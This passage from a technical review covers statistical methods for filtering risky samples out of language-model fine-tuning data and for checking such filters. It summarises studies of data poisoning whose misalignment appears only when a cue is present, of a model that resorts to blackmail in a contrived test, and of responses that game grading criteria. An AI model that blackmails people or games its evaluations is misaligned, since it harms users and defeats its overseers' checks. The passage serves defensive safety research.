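At a 10% limit, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flagged five of the ten p-values in the earlier example, but the new procedure flags only the first two. Raising the cutoff from the second p-value (0.008) to the fifth (0.045) would add three flags, of which up to 10 × 0.037 = 0.37, or 12%, would be expected to be false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still flags these three because the first two are strong enough to keep the average across all five within 10%. At a 20% limit, both procedures flag five.

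Soloff and colleagues proved that the last flag is false with probability exactly ℓ times the benign share. The proof assumes that samples are drawn independently from a two-groups model and that the benign ones have exact p-values. If risk also rises with the score, no other flag is more likely to be false.

This guarantee also holds only on average, and the local rate at the cutoff stabilizes slowly as data accumulate. In one calculation with a target local rate of at most 20%, the actual rate would exceed 24% in 5% of runs with 1,000 tests, and would still exceed 21% in 5% of runs with 64,000 tests.

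The cutoff is even harder to estimate when the cost ratio is high. For the invented dataset at equal costs, the large-sample formula puts the cutoff at a p-value of 0.0026 with a typical error of 0.0009, which corresponds to scores between about 2.7 and 2.9. At a ratio of 50, the p-value at the cutoff is 0.068 and the typical error is 0.064, so the estimated cutoff could easily fall anywhere from 1.1 to well above 2. The total cost changes little between cutoffs of 1.3 and 1.7, but at a cutoff of 2 it is 37% above the minimum.

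### Limiting the chance of a bad run

Benjamini's more basic objection was that selecting by local rate gives the selected set as a whole no known property. He preferred to choose the set with an FDR limit, then use local rates to decide which members deserve attention. Efron was content with this approach. But Cai describes a rule that uses local rates to choose the set itself. It flags samples in order of their local rates, starting with the lowest, for as long as the running average stays at or below 10%. With good estimates and enough data, this keeps the FDR within the limit and misses as few cases as possible.

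An FDR limit applies to the average share of false flags across runs, so many individual runs can still exceed it, as happened with small calibration sets. The method in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (Basu, Saretto and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the chance of such a run, for example by requiring a 95% probability that no more than 10% of the flags are false.

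Local rates make this easy to calculate. Each flagged sample is false with a known probability, so the number of false flags behaves like the number of heads from a set of coins with different biases. The procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the samples from the lowest local rate to the highest.
2. For each k, take the local rates of the first k samples and calculate the probability that more than 10% of these samples are benign.
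3. Flag the largest k for which this probability is 5% or less.

Basu and colleagues proved that, if the distributions are known and the samples are independent, no other rule with the same guarantee finds more true cases on average. In 5,000 simulated runs, a procedure with an FDR limit of 10% exceeded 10% false flags about half the time, while their rule did so in only a small share of runs. On the invented dataset, their rule puts the cutoff near 3.30 and catches about 76 risky samples, compared with 94 under the FDR limit.

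Song and colleagues' bound also applies to a single run and requires only calibration samples that are exchangeable with the benign data. Basu and colleagues' method is valid only if the estimated local rates are correct. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because fifty copies of one instruction count as only one independent sample.

A developer may care more about the risky samples left in the data than about the benign samples wrongly flagged. The same calculation can estimate how many risky samples remain, using each kept sample's probability of being risky. At a cutoff of 1.49, the expected number is 13, and there is about a 95% probability that the true number is 19 or fewer. None of the other rules estimates this number for a particular dataset. But the estimate is a sum of more than 9,000 very small probabilities, all of which depend on the benign share. If the developer estimated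 that share at 97% instead of 98%, the expected number would rise from 13 to about 106.

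## The case against relying on per-sample cutoffs

Removing a fixed share, limiting false flags and weighing probabilities all assume that each sample carries a measurable amount of risk. Some researchers doubt this and think the risk comes from the whole training set, the model that trains on it, and the teacher model that wrote the responses. If they are right, no per-sample cutoff can be correct, however carefully it is calibrated. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in 2026 in which a model still showed a behaviour after being retrained without the samples that seemed to teach it.

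### Removing the examples but not the behaviour

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 samples. They picked seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more than the original, such as using bold type, leaning liberal on politics and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the samples with a language model judge, a classifier trained on activations, and other methods based on activations and gradients. Removing the top 10% or 25% of samples generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random samples. Only about 0.2% of the samples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

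The ranking methods did work on a dataset with a known source of trouble. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 samples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 samples with each method and retrained:

| Ranking method | Risky samples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
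| Gradients | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The gradient method removed slightly more of the risky samples than the activation-shift method but left twice as much misalignment. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of that gap. If the gap is real, power is an incomplete measure of a filter, because it matters which risky samples remain.

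Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned most of the seven behaviours as part of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant data brings this character out. Training on coding problems alone produced every behaviour except refusal, though some were weaker. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. Rosser and Lee used a small sample of the full dataset and trained only a small set of added parameters, so the full training run could give different results.

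### Switching the teacher

A Google DeepMind team that included Josh Engels and Neel Nanda reported a similar failure in June 2026. The team had earlier found that most safety-relevant traits of Gemini seem to come from pretraining (the first, general stage of training) and fine-tuning together, not from later stages. Filtering the fine-tuning data was a natural remedy, but it often failed. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, the team investigated why by studying three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user keeps calling it wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

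The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's public data and trained the pretrained Gemini model on them several times, using responses from a different teacher each time. The model still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it largely did neither when trained on the responses in Olmo's own dataset, which models from other companies had written. The prompts were the same, so the responses must have caused the difference.

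Next, the team looked for the prompts that mattered most. For 734 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only those prompts and Olmo's teachers answered the rest, the trained model doubted the date. When Olmo's teachers answered the 734 and Gemini answered the rest, it didn't. But when the team dropped the 734 prompts entirely and kept Gemini's responses to all the others, the doubt remained almost unchanged. The team found the same pattern for blackmail, using 540 prompts that led to role-play.

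This is a problem for any cutoff. If date mentions were labelled as risky, a filter that flagged all 734 date samples and nothing else would look perfect, but a model trained on the remaining data would still doubt the date. The team suggests that related behaviour in the remaining responses teaches the model the same doubt. Switching the teacher works better because it gives the model examples of the right behaviour, which deletion can't do.

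The team began with seven possible explanations for why filtering fails. The experiments narrowed them down for date confusion and blackmail:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The whole dataset implies a certain character, and the model adopts all its traits | Mild support, because date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses |
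| The data calls up a "Gemini" character that the model learned in pretraining | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Unrelated text carries hidden signals between models with the same starting parameters | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different parameters |
| The prompts don't cover the relevant situations, so the model falls back on pretraining | Ruled out, because changing only the responses removed the traits |
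| Certain prompts cause the trait, whatever the response | Ruled out for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data could change it | Ruled out for the same reason |

Distress was different. It fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher, and the team did not settle why.

Teacher models don't pass on every trait to their students. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions, but its students were no more censored than the model they started from. The study comes from a company that promotes its own finance model, and the teacher's political censorship may rarely appear in financial data.

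### Poisoned data that needs clean data

The effect of a sample can also depend on the harmless samples around it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on responses that gamed their grading criteria, each paired with an instruction to do so. When asked unrelated questions with the same instruction present, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. The rate was higher, at 15.7%, after training on a dataset of the same size in which only a fifth of the samples were of this kind and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks.

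The model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time when an ordinary prompt replaced the instruction. A developer who retrained and tested the model without the instruction would have missed the problem.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression on two features, one for the task and one for a cue (such as the instruction) that appears only in the poisoned samples. Every poisoned sample has both features, so the poisoned data alone doesn't determine which one predicts the bad behaviour. Regularisation, a penalty for moving far from the original model, favours the task feature because that feature is larger and needs a smaller adjustment. The model then shows little of the behaviour in a conversation that contains the cue but not the task. Clean samples contain the task without the behaviour, which makes the cue the better explanation.

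In the regression, the share of the behaviour that appears when the cue is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express the strength of the penalty on the task and on the cue as equivalent numbers of samples. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned samples alone gives L of about 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean samples raises it to 63%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

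Training a model on a group of samples alone, as He and colleagues did to measure risk, would have made these poisoned samples look nearly harmless.

It is unclear how common the effect is. Clarke and colleagues tested a small image classifier and two small open-weight models, the latter on data they had constructed for the purpose. They did not test full fine-tuning of larger models. The regression also does not explain why poisoning sometimes worked without any clean data when there were enough poisoned samples. The earlier studies they review found that clean data weakened poisoning, left it unchanged or confined it to the cue, so there is little reason to expect that adding benign data usually makes a model less safe.

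### Risk that differs between models

A developer who scores data for one model can't assume the scores hold for another. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that a sample's risk depends on the change in behaviour it requires of the model. If a model refuses a harmless request, training it to answer that request teaches it to replace a refusal with an answer, and it may then refuse fewer harmful requests too. All three models they tested refused fewer harmful requests after such training, although a content classifier had passed every prompt and response in the training data.

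How much a dataset required the model to change was not enough to predict the damage. Two datasets that the original model refused almost equally often could produce attack success rates that differed more than tenfold. The damage was large only when the model couldn't fit the data by learning a narrow rule that left its other refusals intact. A sample's risk therefore depends on the model, because another model might have answered the request even before fine-tuning. It also depends on the other samples, because a narrow rule has to fit all of them. Zhang and colleagues' compliance score approximates how much a sample requires the model to change, but one sample's score can't show whether such a rule exists.

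A sample's risk may even vary between training runs of the same model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of random numbers and could change a model's stated favourite animal by leaving out selected numbers. The best numbers to leave out differed between models, and between runs with a different random seed or data order. The result is preliminary, and a favourite animal is a much less serious trait than a willingness to help with crimes.

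Still, risk is not entirely specific to the model, since the small model of Reddy and colleagues produced scores that helped larger ones. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, whose filter shares only its name with the one by Zhang and colleagues, pooled scores from three models: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. For each of them, Wu and colleagues collected activations for unsafe and safe responses to harmful prompts, and found the main directions along which each set lies. If U is a matrix whose columns are these directions, the share of an activation h that lies along them is

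φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖².

A sample's score is φ for the unsafe directions minus φ for the safe ones, averaged over the three models. Wu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring samples from Alpaca and fine-tuned four models that had played no part in the scoring. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions:

| Model | No filter | Random removal | Pooled score |
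|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium | 62.0% | 59.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1% | 29.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.1% | 41.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 22.1% | 8.8% |

The filter reduced attack success by about two-thirds. Qwen3 belongs to the same family as one of the scoring models, but the others do not, so much of the risk in Alpaca seems to be shared across models. Averaging the scores should favour this shared risk, so a sample that is dangerous for only one model could still get a low score.

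### Masking tokens

Some researchers accept that the sample is the wrong unit and score smaller pieces of text. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose TOSS, a method that scores tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. They found that fine-tuning moved a model toward a deliberately unsafe one most strongly in the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal would normally begin. Some later tokens, including ordinary-looking ones, also showed large shifts. Excluding the first five tokens of every response from training made the model safer but less useful.

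TOSS therefore scores every token. It trains one reference model on harmful data and another on good examples of the intended task. The score of a token is

log(P_harmful / P_useful),

where the two probabilities are those that the reference models assign to the token in its context. TOSS masks the highest-scoring tokens, which means that the model still reads them but does not learn to produce them. The rest of the sample stays in the training data. Li, Liu and colleagues report that this gave safer and more useful models than SEAL, the sample filter of Shen and colleagues.

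TOSS did less well in tests by Wu and colleagues. It lowered Phi-3's attack success rate from 62.0% to 39.5%, left Gemma 2's unchanged, and raised Qwen3's and Gemma 3's by 6 and 9 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to models splitting text into tokens differently, so that a mask made for one model may not fit another. TOSS competes with their own method, which masks phrases instead of tokens. On Qwen3, masking phrases gave a slightly lower attack success rate than removing whole samples on one benchmark (10.1% against 11.4%) and a slightly higher one on another (16.2% against 14.7%).

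Masking individual tokens wastes less data than removing whole samples, but the developer still has to choose a cutoff. TOSS, for example, ranks all the tokens in the dataset and masks a fixed share chosen by the developer.

### Changing the training

Other methods keep the suspect samples and change what the model learns from them. Inoculation prompting (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, for example by telling the model to hard-code a solution so that it passes the tests. The model then tends to associate the behaviour with the request and shows it less when the request is absent. The technique reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings with little loss of the skills the data was meant to teach. But the instruction in Clarke and colleagues' experiment was an inoculation prompt, and the misalignment appeared when it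 was present. The developer also has to know which behaviour to name, which is difficult when the data looks harmless.

A developer can also add data that demonstrates the wanted behaviour. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that described Gemini as having certain traits, then on synthetic conversations in which it showed those traits. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike those in the training data. Another option is to add penalties or constraints to the training itself, but Li, Liu and colleagues argue that these often limit how well the model adapts to its new task.

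### How much of the risk single samples carry

Defenders of filtering reply that fixed-share filters do lower attack success rates, often by much more than random removal does. The filters couldn't do this if scores for single samples contained no information about risk. The dispute is therefore over how much of the risk single samples carry, which seems to depend on the behaviour.

Filtering worked well against risky financial advice, where a distinct group of samples taught the behaviour. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *GhostBusters*, agree that a language model judge can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but say that the source is much harder to find when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. The failures reported by Rosser and Lee and by Google DeepMind mostly concern habits of style and character, which a model may have learned before fine-tuning.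 They are weaker evidence about the loss of refusals, which most safety filters try to prevent.

Rosser and Lee could reliably filter out only one behaviour, refusal. Removing the samples that ranked highest for refusal made the model refuse less. Refusals returned when they then added the top-ranked samples to a training set of coding problems, so identifiable samples can teach a model to refuse.

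Studies of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, also support the defenders of per-sample cutoffs. Ai2, which develops Olmo, reports that the company Goodfire traced part of a loss of safety in Olmo to pairs whose preferred response complied with a harmful request. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used activations on individual pairs to predict how training would change the model's values. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes, so the individual pairs contained much, but not all, of the information needed to predict those changes.

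A filter could still help even under the regression of Clarke and colleagues, in which L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data a developer adds. With their illustrative constants, that limit is 77% for 5,000 poisoned samples but only 6% for 100. Removing most of the poisoned samples would therefore prevent most of the harm, provided that some score could find them, which is harder when an attacker has disguised them.

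### What an FDR limit would mean without risky samples

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of flagged samples that are benign, so it is defined only if each sample has a fixed status as risky or benign. If a sample's status depends on which other samples remain, the filter changes the statuses as it removes data. The false discovery proportion then has no definite value, and a 10% limit on its average has no meaning. Better calibration would not help, because the calibration labels also treat each sample's status as fixed.

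A definition that calls a sample risky only if removing it alone would make the trained model safer can miss samples that are harmful together. Suppose any 20 of the 200 risky samples in the invented dataset are enough to undo the model's safety training. Removing one leaves 199, so the model is no safer. By this definition none of the 200 is risky, and a filter that removed exactly those samples would have a false discovery proportion of 100%, even though it had preserved the model's safety training.

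Averaging a sample's effect over many random subsets of the data would avoid this difficulty, since some subsets would contain just under 20 of the others. But in the regression of Clarke and colleagues, closely matched clean samples also increase the bad behaviour, so this method would count harmless text as risky. It would also require many training runs, and the results would apply to only one model.

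Labelling samples by content gives each one a fixed status, except where readers disagree. Conformal selection could then limit the share of samples removed wrongly according to those labels, even if the labels were unrelated to the trained model's safety. With a 10% limit, on average over runs, at most 10% of the removed samples would be ones the labellers would have kept. That could reassure a customer worried about losing good data, but the developer would still have to train and test the model to find out whether it had become safer.

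## How to check flags without true labels

Real data, unlike the invented dataset, doesn't come with the true status of each sample, so a developer has to check whether flags are right. How to check depends on whether "risky" refers to a sample's content or to its effect on the model. The developer can check content by reading samples, having a language model judge them, or planting samples of known status, but checking effect requires retraining the model. The two checks can disagree, as in one experiment where almost half of a filter's flags were wrong according to the labels, yet filtering with it produced a safer model than filtering by the labels.

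### Reading some of the flags and some of the rest

With the FDR limit at 10%, the filter in the running example flags about 104 samples, of which 94 are risky. It misses another 106 risky samples, which make up 1.07% of the 9,896 it keeps. Reading all 104 flags at one a minute takes less than two hours and shows that nine out of ten are right. But the filter missed more than half of the risky samples, so a developer who read only the flags might think it worked better than it did.

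Reading flags can't reveal misses. Suppose that another 500 of the 10,000 samples were risky but scored just like benign ones, as Qi and colleagues' identity samples did with content classifiers. At the same cutoff, the filter would probably flag one of them at most:

| | Original data | With 500 hidden risky samples |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 104 | 104 |
| Risky samples among the flags | 94 | 94 |
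| Risky samples kept | 106 | 606 |
| Power | 47% | 13% |
| Risky samples expected in 300 kept ones | 3 | 18 |

Only the last row would alert the developer. Search engineers have the same problem when they estimate what share of the relevant documents a search has found. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) estimates this share from two random samples, one of the documents the search retrieved and one of those it didn't. Lawyers who review documents for a court case call the proportion of unread documents that are relevant "elusion", as defined in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021).

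A developer might read 300 kept samples and find no risky ones. If a share r of the kept samples is risky, the chance of this is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%. For n samples it is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. A good approximation is 3/n, which here gives 1%, or about 99 of the 9,896 kept samples. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that there are none. In the example there are 106, slightly more than the limit allows. An audit of 300 would miss all of them about 4% of the time, and a 95% limit permits errors that often.

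More often, the audit would find about three risky samples in 300. That result is consistent with about 20 to 290 risky samples in the kept pile, so the filter's power could be anywhere from 25% to 82%. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal review on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. That margin is for the worst case, where half of the documents are relevant. In the example, reading 2,399 samples would take 40 hours and typically narrow the range to between 70 and 160 missed samples. To show that no more than ten risky samples remain, a reviewer would have to read nearly 3,000 and find none.

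Reading the kept samples with the highest scores finds misses more quickly. In the example, 287 kept samples score between 2 and 3.08, and they include 75 of the 106 misses. But those 287 are not a random sample, and they would include only about 11 of the 500 hidden samples, so the developer still needs to read a random selection of the rest.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model can read every sample in the dataset, but it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity, a, is the share of risky samples that it calls risky. Its specificity, b, is the share of benign samples that it calls benign. If r is the true share of risky samples in a pile, the judge calls a share p of the pile risky, where

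p = a·r + (1 − b)(1 − r).

The first term counts the risky samples it recognises and the second its false alarms. Solving for r gives

r = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate a and b from human-labelled samples and give a confidence interval that allows for errors in those estimates.

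*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports realistic values for a good judge. GPT-5.4 had to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. That is a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Suppose a judge did equally well on the 391 samples that a cutoff of 2 flags in the running example, of which 168 are risky. It would call about 154 of them risky, or 39.3%. The correction gives

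(0.393 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 43%,

which is the true precision. With a and b measured on 70 and 94 samples, the typical error is about 3 percentage points.

The same judge is nearly useless on the samples that the FDR cutoff keeps. It would flag about 405 of the 9,896 as risky, almost four times the true number of 106, because 312 of the flags would be false alarms. The correction recovers the true number only if the judge's false alarm rate is known exactly, and three false alarms in 94 benign samples are compatible with a rate between 0.7% and 9%. At 0.7%, the corrected number of misses would be about 390, and at anything above 4.1% it would be zero. The developer would need about 1,400 labelled benign samples to make this estimate as precise as one from reading 300 randomly chosen kept samples.

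The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the samples used to measure them as on the samples being corrected. This may not hold if a developer measures the judge on flags they have already labelled and applies the result to the kept samples, because benign samples with low scores may be easier to recognise. If the judge's specificity on those samples is 98% but the correction uses 96.8%, it gives an estimate of minus 33 risky samples.

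A judge's error rates can differ widely between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. For this judge, a + b − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. Because the correction divides by a + b − 1, a mismatch in the rates causes larger errors when the judge is weak.

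Some judges are very weak. Choi and colleagues asked the model they were about to fine-tune whether each training sample was harmful. Llama 2 identified harmful samples worse than chance, and filtering on Vicuna's answers would have removed most of the dataset. Newer judges do much better on obvious harm, as Rosser and Lee's did on risky financial advice.

### Prediction-powered inference

A developer who can label a random subset of the data being checked doesn't need to know the judge's error rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses those labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it from the judge's overall figure. Suppose the judge calls 4.1% of all the kept samples risky. In a random 300 of them, it calls 12 risky and a human reader finds 3. The judge overcounts by 9 in 300, or 3%, so the estimate is 4.1% − 3% = 1.1%. The method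 is valid whatever kind of errors the judge makes, as long as the 300 are drawn at random and weren't used to improve the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if they were used this way, the judge's errors on them would look too small.

Valid does not mean precise. Here the typical error is about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.6 for the reader's 300 labels alone, so the judge has made the estimate worse. A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

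r ≈ (reader's share in the 300) + λ × (judge's share in the whole pile − judge's share in the 300).

With λ = 0 the method doesn't use the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the same as the original version. The best λ here is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 1% + 0.2 × (4.1% − 4%) = 1.02%.

How much work this saves depends on how well the judge's labels predict the reader's. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by about R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the reader's. For the judge in this example, R² is 72% on the flags at a cutoff of 2 but only 19% on the samples that the FDR cutoff keeps. This judge can therefore replace most of the human reading of flags, but little of the reading needed to find misses.

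*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 votes, in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Each method used human labels for a random 10% of the votes to produce a 90% confidence interval for the share that one chatbot won. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true share about 90% of the time, as intended. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide. Treating the judge's answers as correct gave intervals that never contained the true share for some pairs of chatbots.

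Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled samples come from a different source than the pile. The older correction stays unbiased if the two sources differ only in their share of risky samples and the judge's error rates are the same on both. This advantage rarely matters to a developer checking a filter, who can label a random sample of the whole pile, so PPI++ is the better choice.

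### Accepting only some of the judge's labels

These corrections estimate how many flags are wrong but not which ones. Conformal labelling, the method in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, picks out individual labels that are probably right and leaves the others to people. It is a form of conformal selection in which the null hypothesis is that the judge's label is wrong:

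1. Label n random samples by hand, and find the n₀ that the judge got wrong.
2. Give each remaining sample a p-value by ranking the judge's uncertainty about it among its uncertainties on those n₀ errors. A low p-value means that the judge was rarely this confident when it was wrong.
3. Run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the chosen limit times (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), and accept the labels that it selects.

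On average, the share of wrong labels among the accepted ones then stays within the limit, if all the samples are drawn independently from one source. Like Storey's correction, the factor in the last step keeps the procedure from being too strict, which matters most when the judge makes few errors. In one test, a model got 6.6% of math problems wrong. With a 5% limit, the ordinary procedure accepted 0.1% of the correct answers and the adjusted one accepted 94.75%. On medical exam questions, another model was wrong 33% of the time. With a 10% limit, the method accepted 38% of its answers, and 9.9% of those were wrong.

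The tests covered images, exam questions, math and code, but not safety labels. Risky samples are rare, so the overall error rate can be low even when most "risky" labels are wrong. The judge with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity is wrong about only 3.3% of the kept samples. With a 5% limit, the method could accept all of its labels, including the 405 "risky" ones, 77% of which are wrong. Even a judge that called everything benign would be wrong only 1.07% of the time. The paper describes an extension that limits errors separately within groups, which a developer could apply to the samples judged risky and those judged benign.

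### Planting known risky samples

A developer can measure the filter's power directly by adding risky samples to the data, running the filter and counting how many of them it flags. This doesn't require labeling the original data. The test also works when risk is defined by effect, because the developer can add a set known to damage the model, such as the ten identity samples of Qi and colleagues.

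Choi and colleagues came close to such a test with SAFT, because their question-and-answer pairs already had labels. The filter, which scores samples along a single direction, caught 59% of the harmful ones. A version with 16 directions caught 79%, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 54% to 35%. Counting how many planted samples each version caught would still favour the second, because that count measures only power, the share of harmful samples caught, and a filter that flagged everything would score perfectly on it.

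The count is also imprecise unless the developer plants a lot of samples. If the filter catches 23 of 50, its power for samples of that kind could be from 32% to 61%, and estimating it to within 5 points takes nearly 400 planted samples. But planting many samples can change the filter. If a developer adds 200 typical risky samples to the running example and then runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the extra high scores lower the cutoff from 3.08 to about 2.81. The filter then catches 58% of the planted samples, but without them it catches only 47% of the risky samples in the original data. Setting the cutoff before planting avoids this. For a score like SAFT's, the developer also needs to compute the direction before planting, because planted samples can pull it towards themselves.

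A harder problem is that planted samples may be easier to catch than real ones. The obvious place to get planted samples is a public dataset of harmful requests with harmful answers, but many risk scores are built from the same kind of data. For example, Li and colleagues took five unsafe reference responses from each of 20 categories in a public safety dataset, and they note that their filter depends on the choice of references. A sample planted from that dataset would closely resemble the references.

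If the planted samples in the running example scored 4 on average instead of 3, the filter would catch 82% of them. A developer who assumed the same rate for the original data would estimate from the 94 correct flags that it contained about 114 risky samples, and so that the filter missed about 20, when the filter actually missed 106. Planting several kinds of samples and reporting the rate for each would show some of the variation in this rate, but not for kinds of risk that the developer hasn't thought of.

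### Retraining on the top and bottom of a ranking

If risk means effect, the usual check is to fine-tune one model on the highest-scoring samples, another on the lowest-scoring ones and a third on random ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for DataShield, which scores samples by how far they shift activations towards compliance, and for other scores, including the probability of harm according to a content classifier, Llama Guard 3. Li and colleagues did it for their own filter, LARF. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 on DirectHarm4 after training on 1,000 samples:

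| Score and data | Highest 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Lowest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataShield, Alpaca | 63.75% | 36.75% | 1.5% |
| DataShield, Dolly | 91% | 37% | 2% |
| LARF, Alpaca | 52% | 25% | 0.75% |
| LARF, Dolly | 79.25% | 55.25% | 7.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, Dolly | 82.5% | 37% | 66.75% |

Before fine-tuning, the rate was 12.75% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 11.25% in Li and colleagues'. Both filters separate the extremes very well. Fine-tuning on the samples they rank lowest even made the model safer.

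The last row shows why the bottom group is necessary. Testing only the top group would have made the content classifier look almost as good as DataShield. But the 1,000 Dolly samples that the classifier rated safest did much more damage than random samples, so its low ratings did not reliably identify safe training data. The size of that gap is uncertain because the random baseline for Dolly was 37% in one paper and 55.25% in the other, even though both averaged three draws.

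This test does not check the cutoff, because the developer trains on the two ends of the ranking and would get the same result whether the filter later removed 1% of the data or 40%. In Zhang and colleagues' results, training on the lowest 1,000 Dolly samples gave an attack success rate of 2%, but training on everything left after removing the top 20% gave 60%. The cutoff was much too high, even though the ranking was right at both ends.

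A more relevant test would be to train on samples just below the cutoff. In the running example, about 95 samples score between 2.5 and 3.08, and about 45 of them are risky. If training on that group damaged the model, the developer would know to lower the cutoff. If it didn't, the group could still be risky. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned samples, for example, did little harm without clean data.

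Response length complicates comparisons between the highest- and lowest-ranked samples. The Alpaca samples that LARF ranked highest for Llama 3 had responses of 354 tokens on average, while those it ranked lowest had 47. For Dolly the averages were 320 and 14. Equal numbers of samples therefore contained very different amounts of training text. Li and colleagues suspect that length contributes to the loss of safety, since models usually refuse briefly and long, point-by-point answers may break that habit. If so, a filter that removed long responses might do nearly as well as LARF. Random samples with responses as long as those in the top-ranked ones would be a better control than a purely random set.

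### Retraining after filtering

The most direct check on a cutoff is to train on what the filter keeps and compare the result with a model trained after random removal of the same number of samples. Choi and colleagues also trained on a version from which they had removed every sample labelled harmful. The table gives the share of Llama 2's answers that a moderation model judged harmful when 30% of the 3,000 training samples were harmful:

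| Training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| All samples | 40.9% |
| After random removal | 37.5% |
| After removing every sample labelled harmful | 32.0% |
| After filtering with SAFT | 29.6% |

Judged by the labels, SAFT was a poor filter, because almost half of its flags were false and it left many harmful samples in the data. Yet it produced a safer model than removing exactly the samples labelled harmful. Choi and colleagues conclude that some samples labelled benign still make the model less safe, and that SAFT removed some of them. If they are right, some of the flags counted as false removed samples that reduced safety, so the labels are a bad standard for judging the flags. A rule that limited false flags according to these labels would have tended to make the model less safe.

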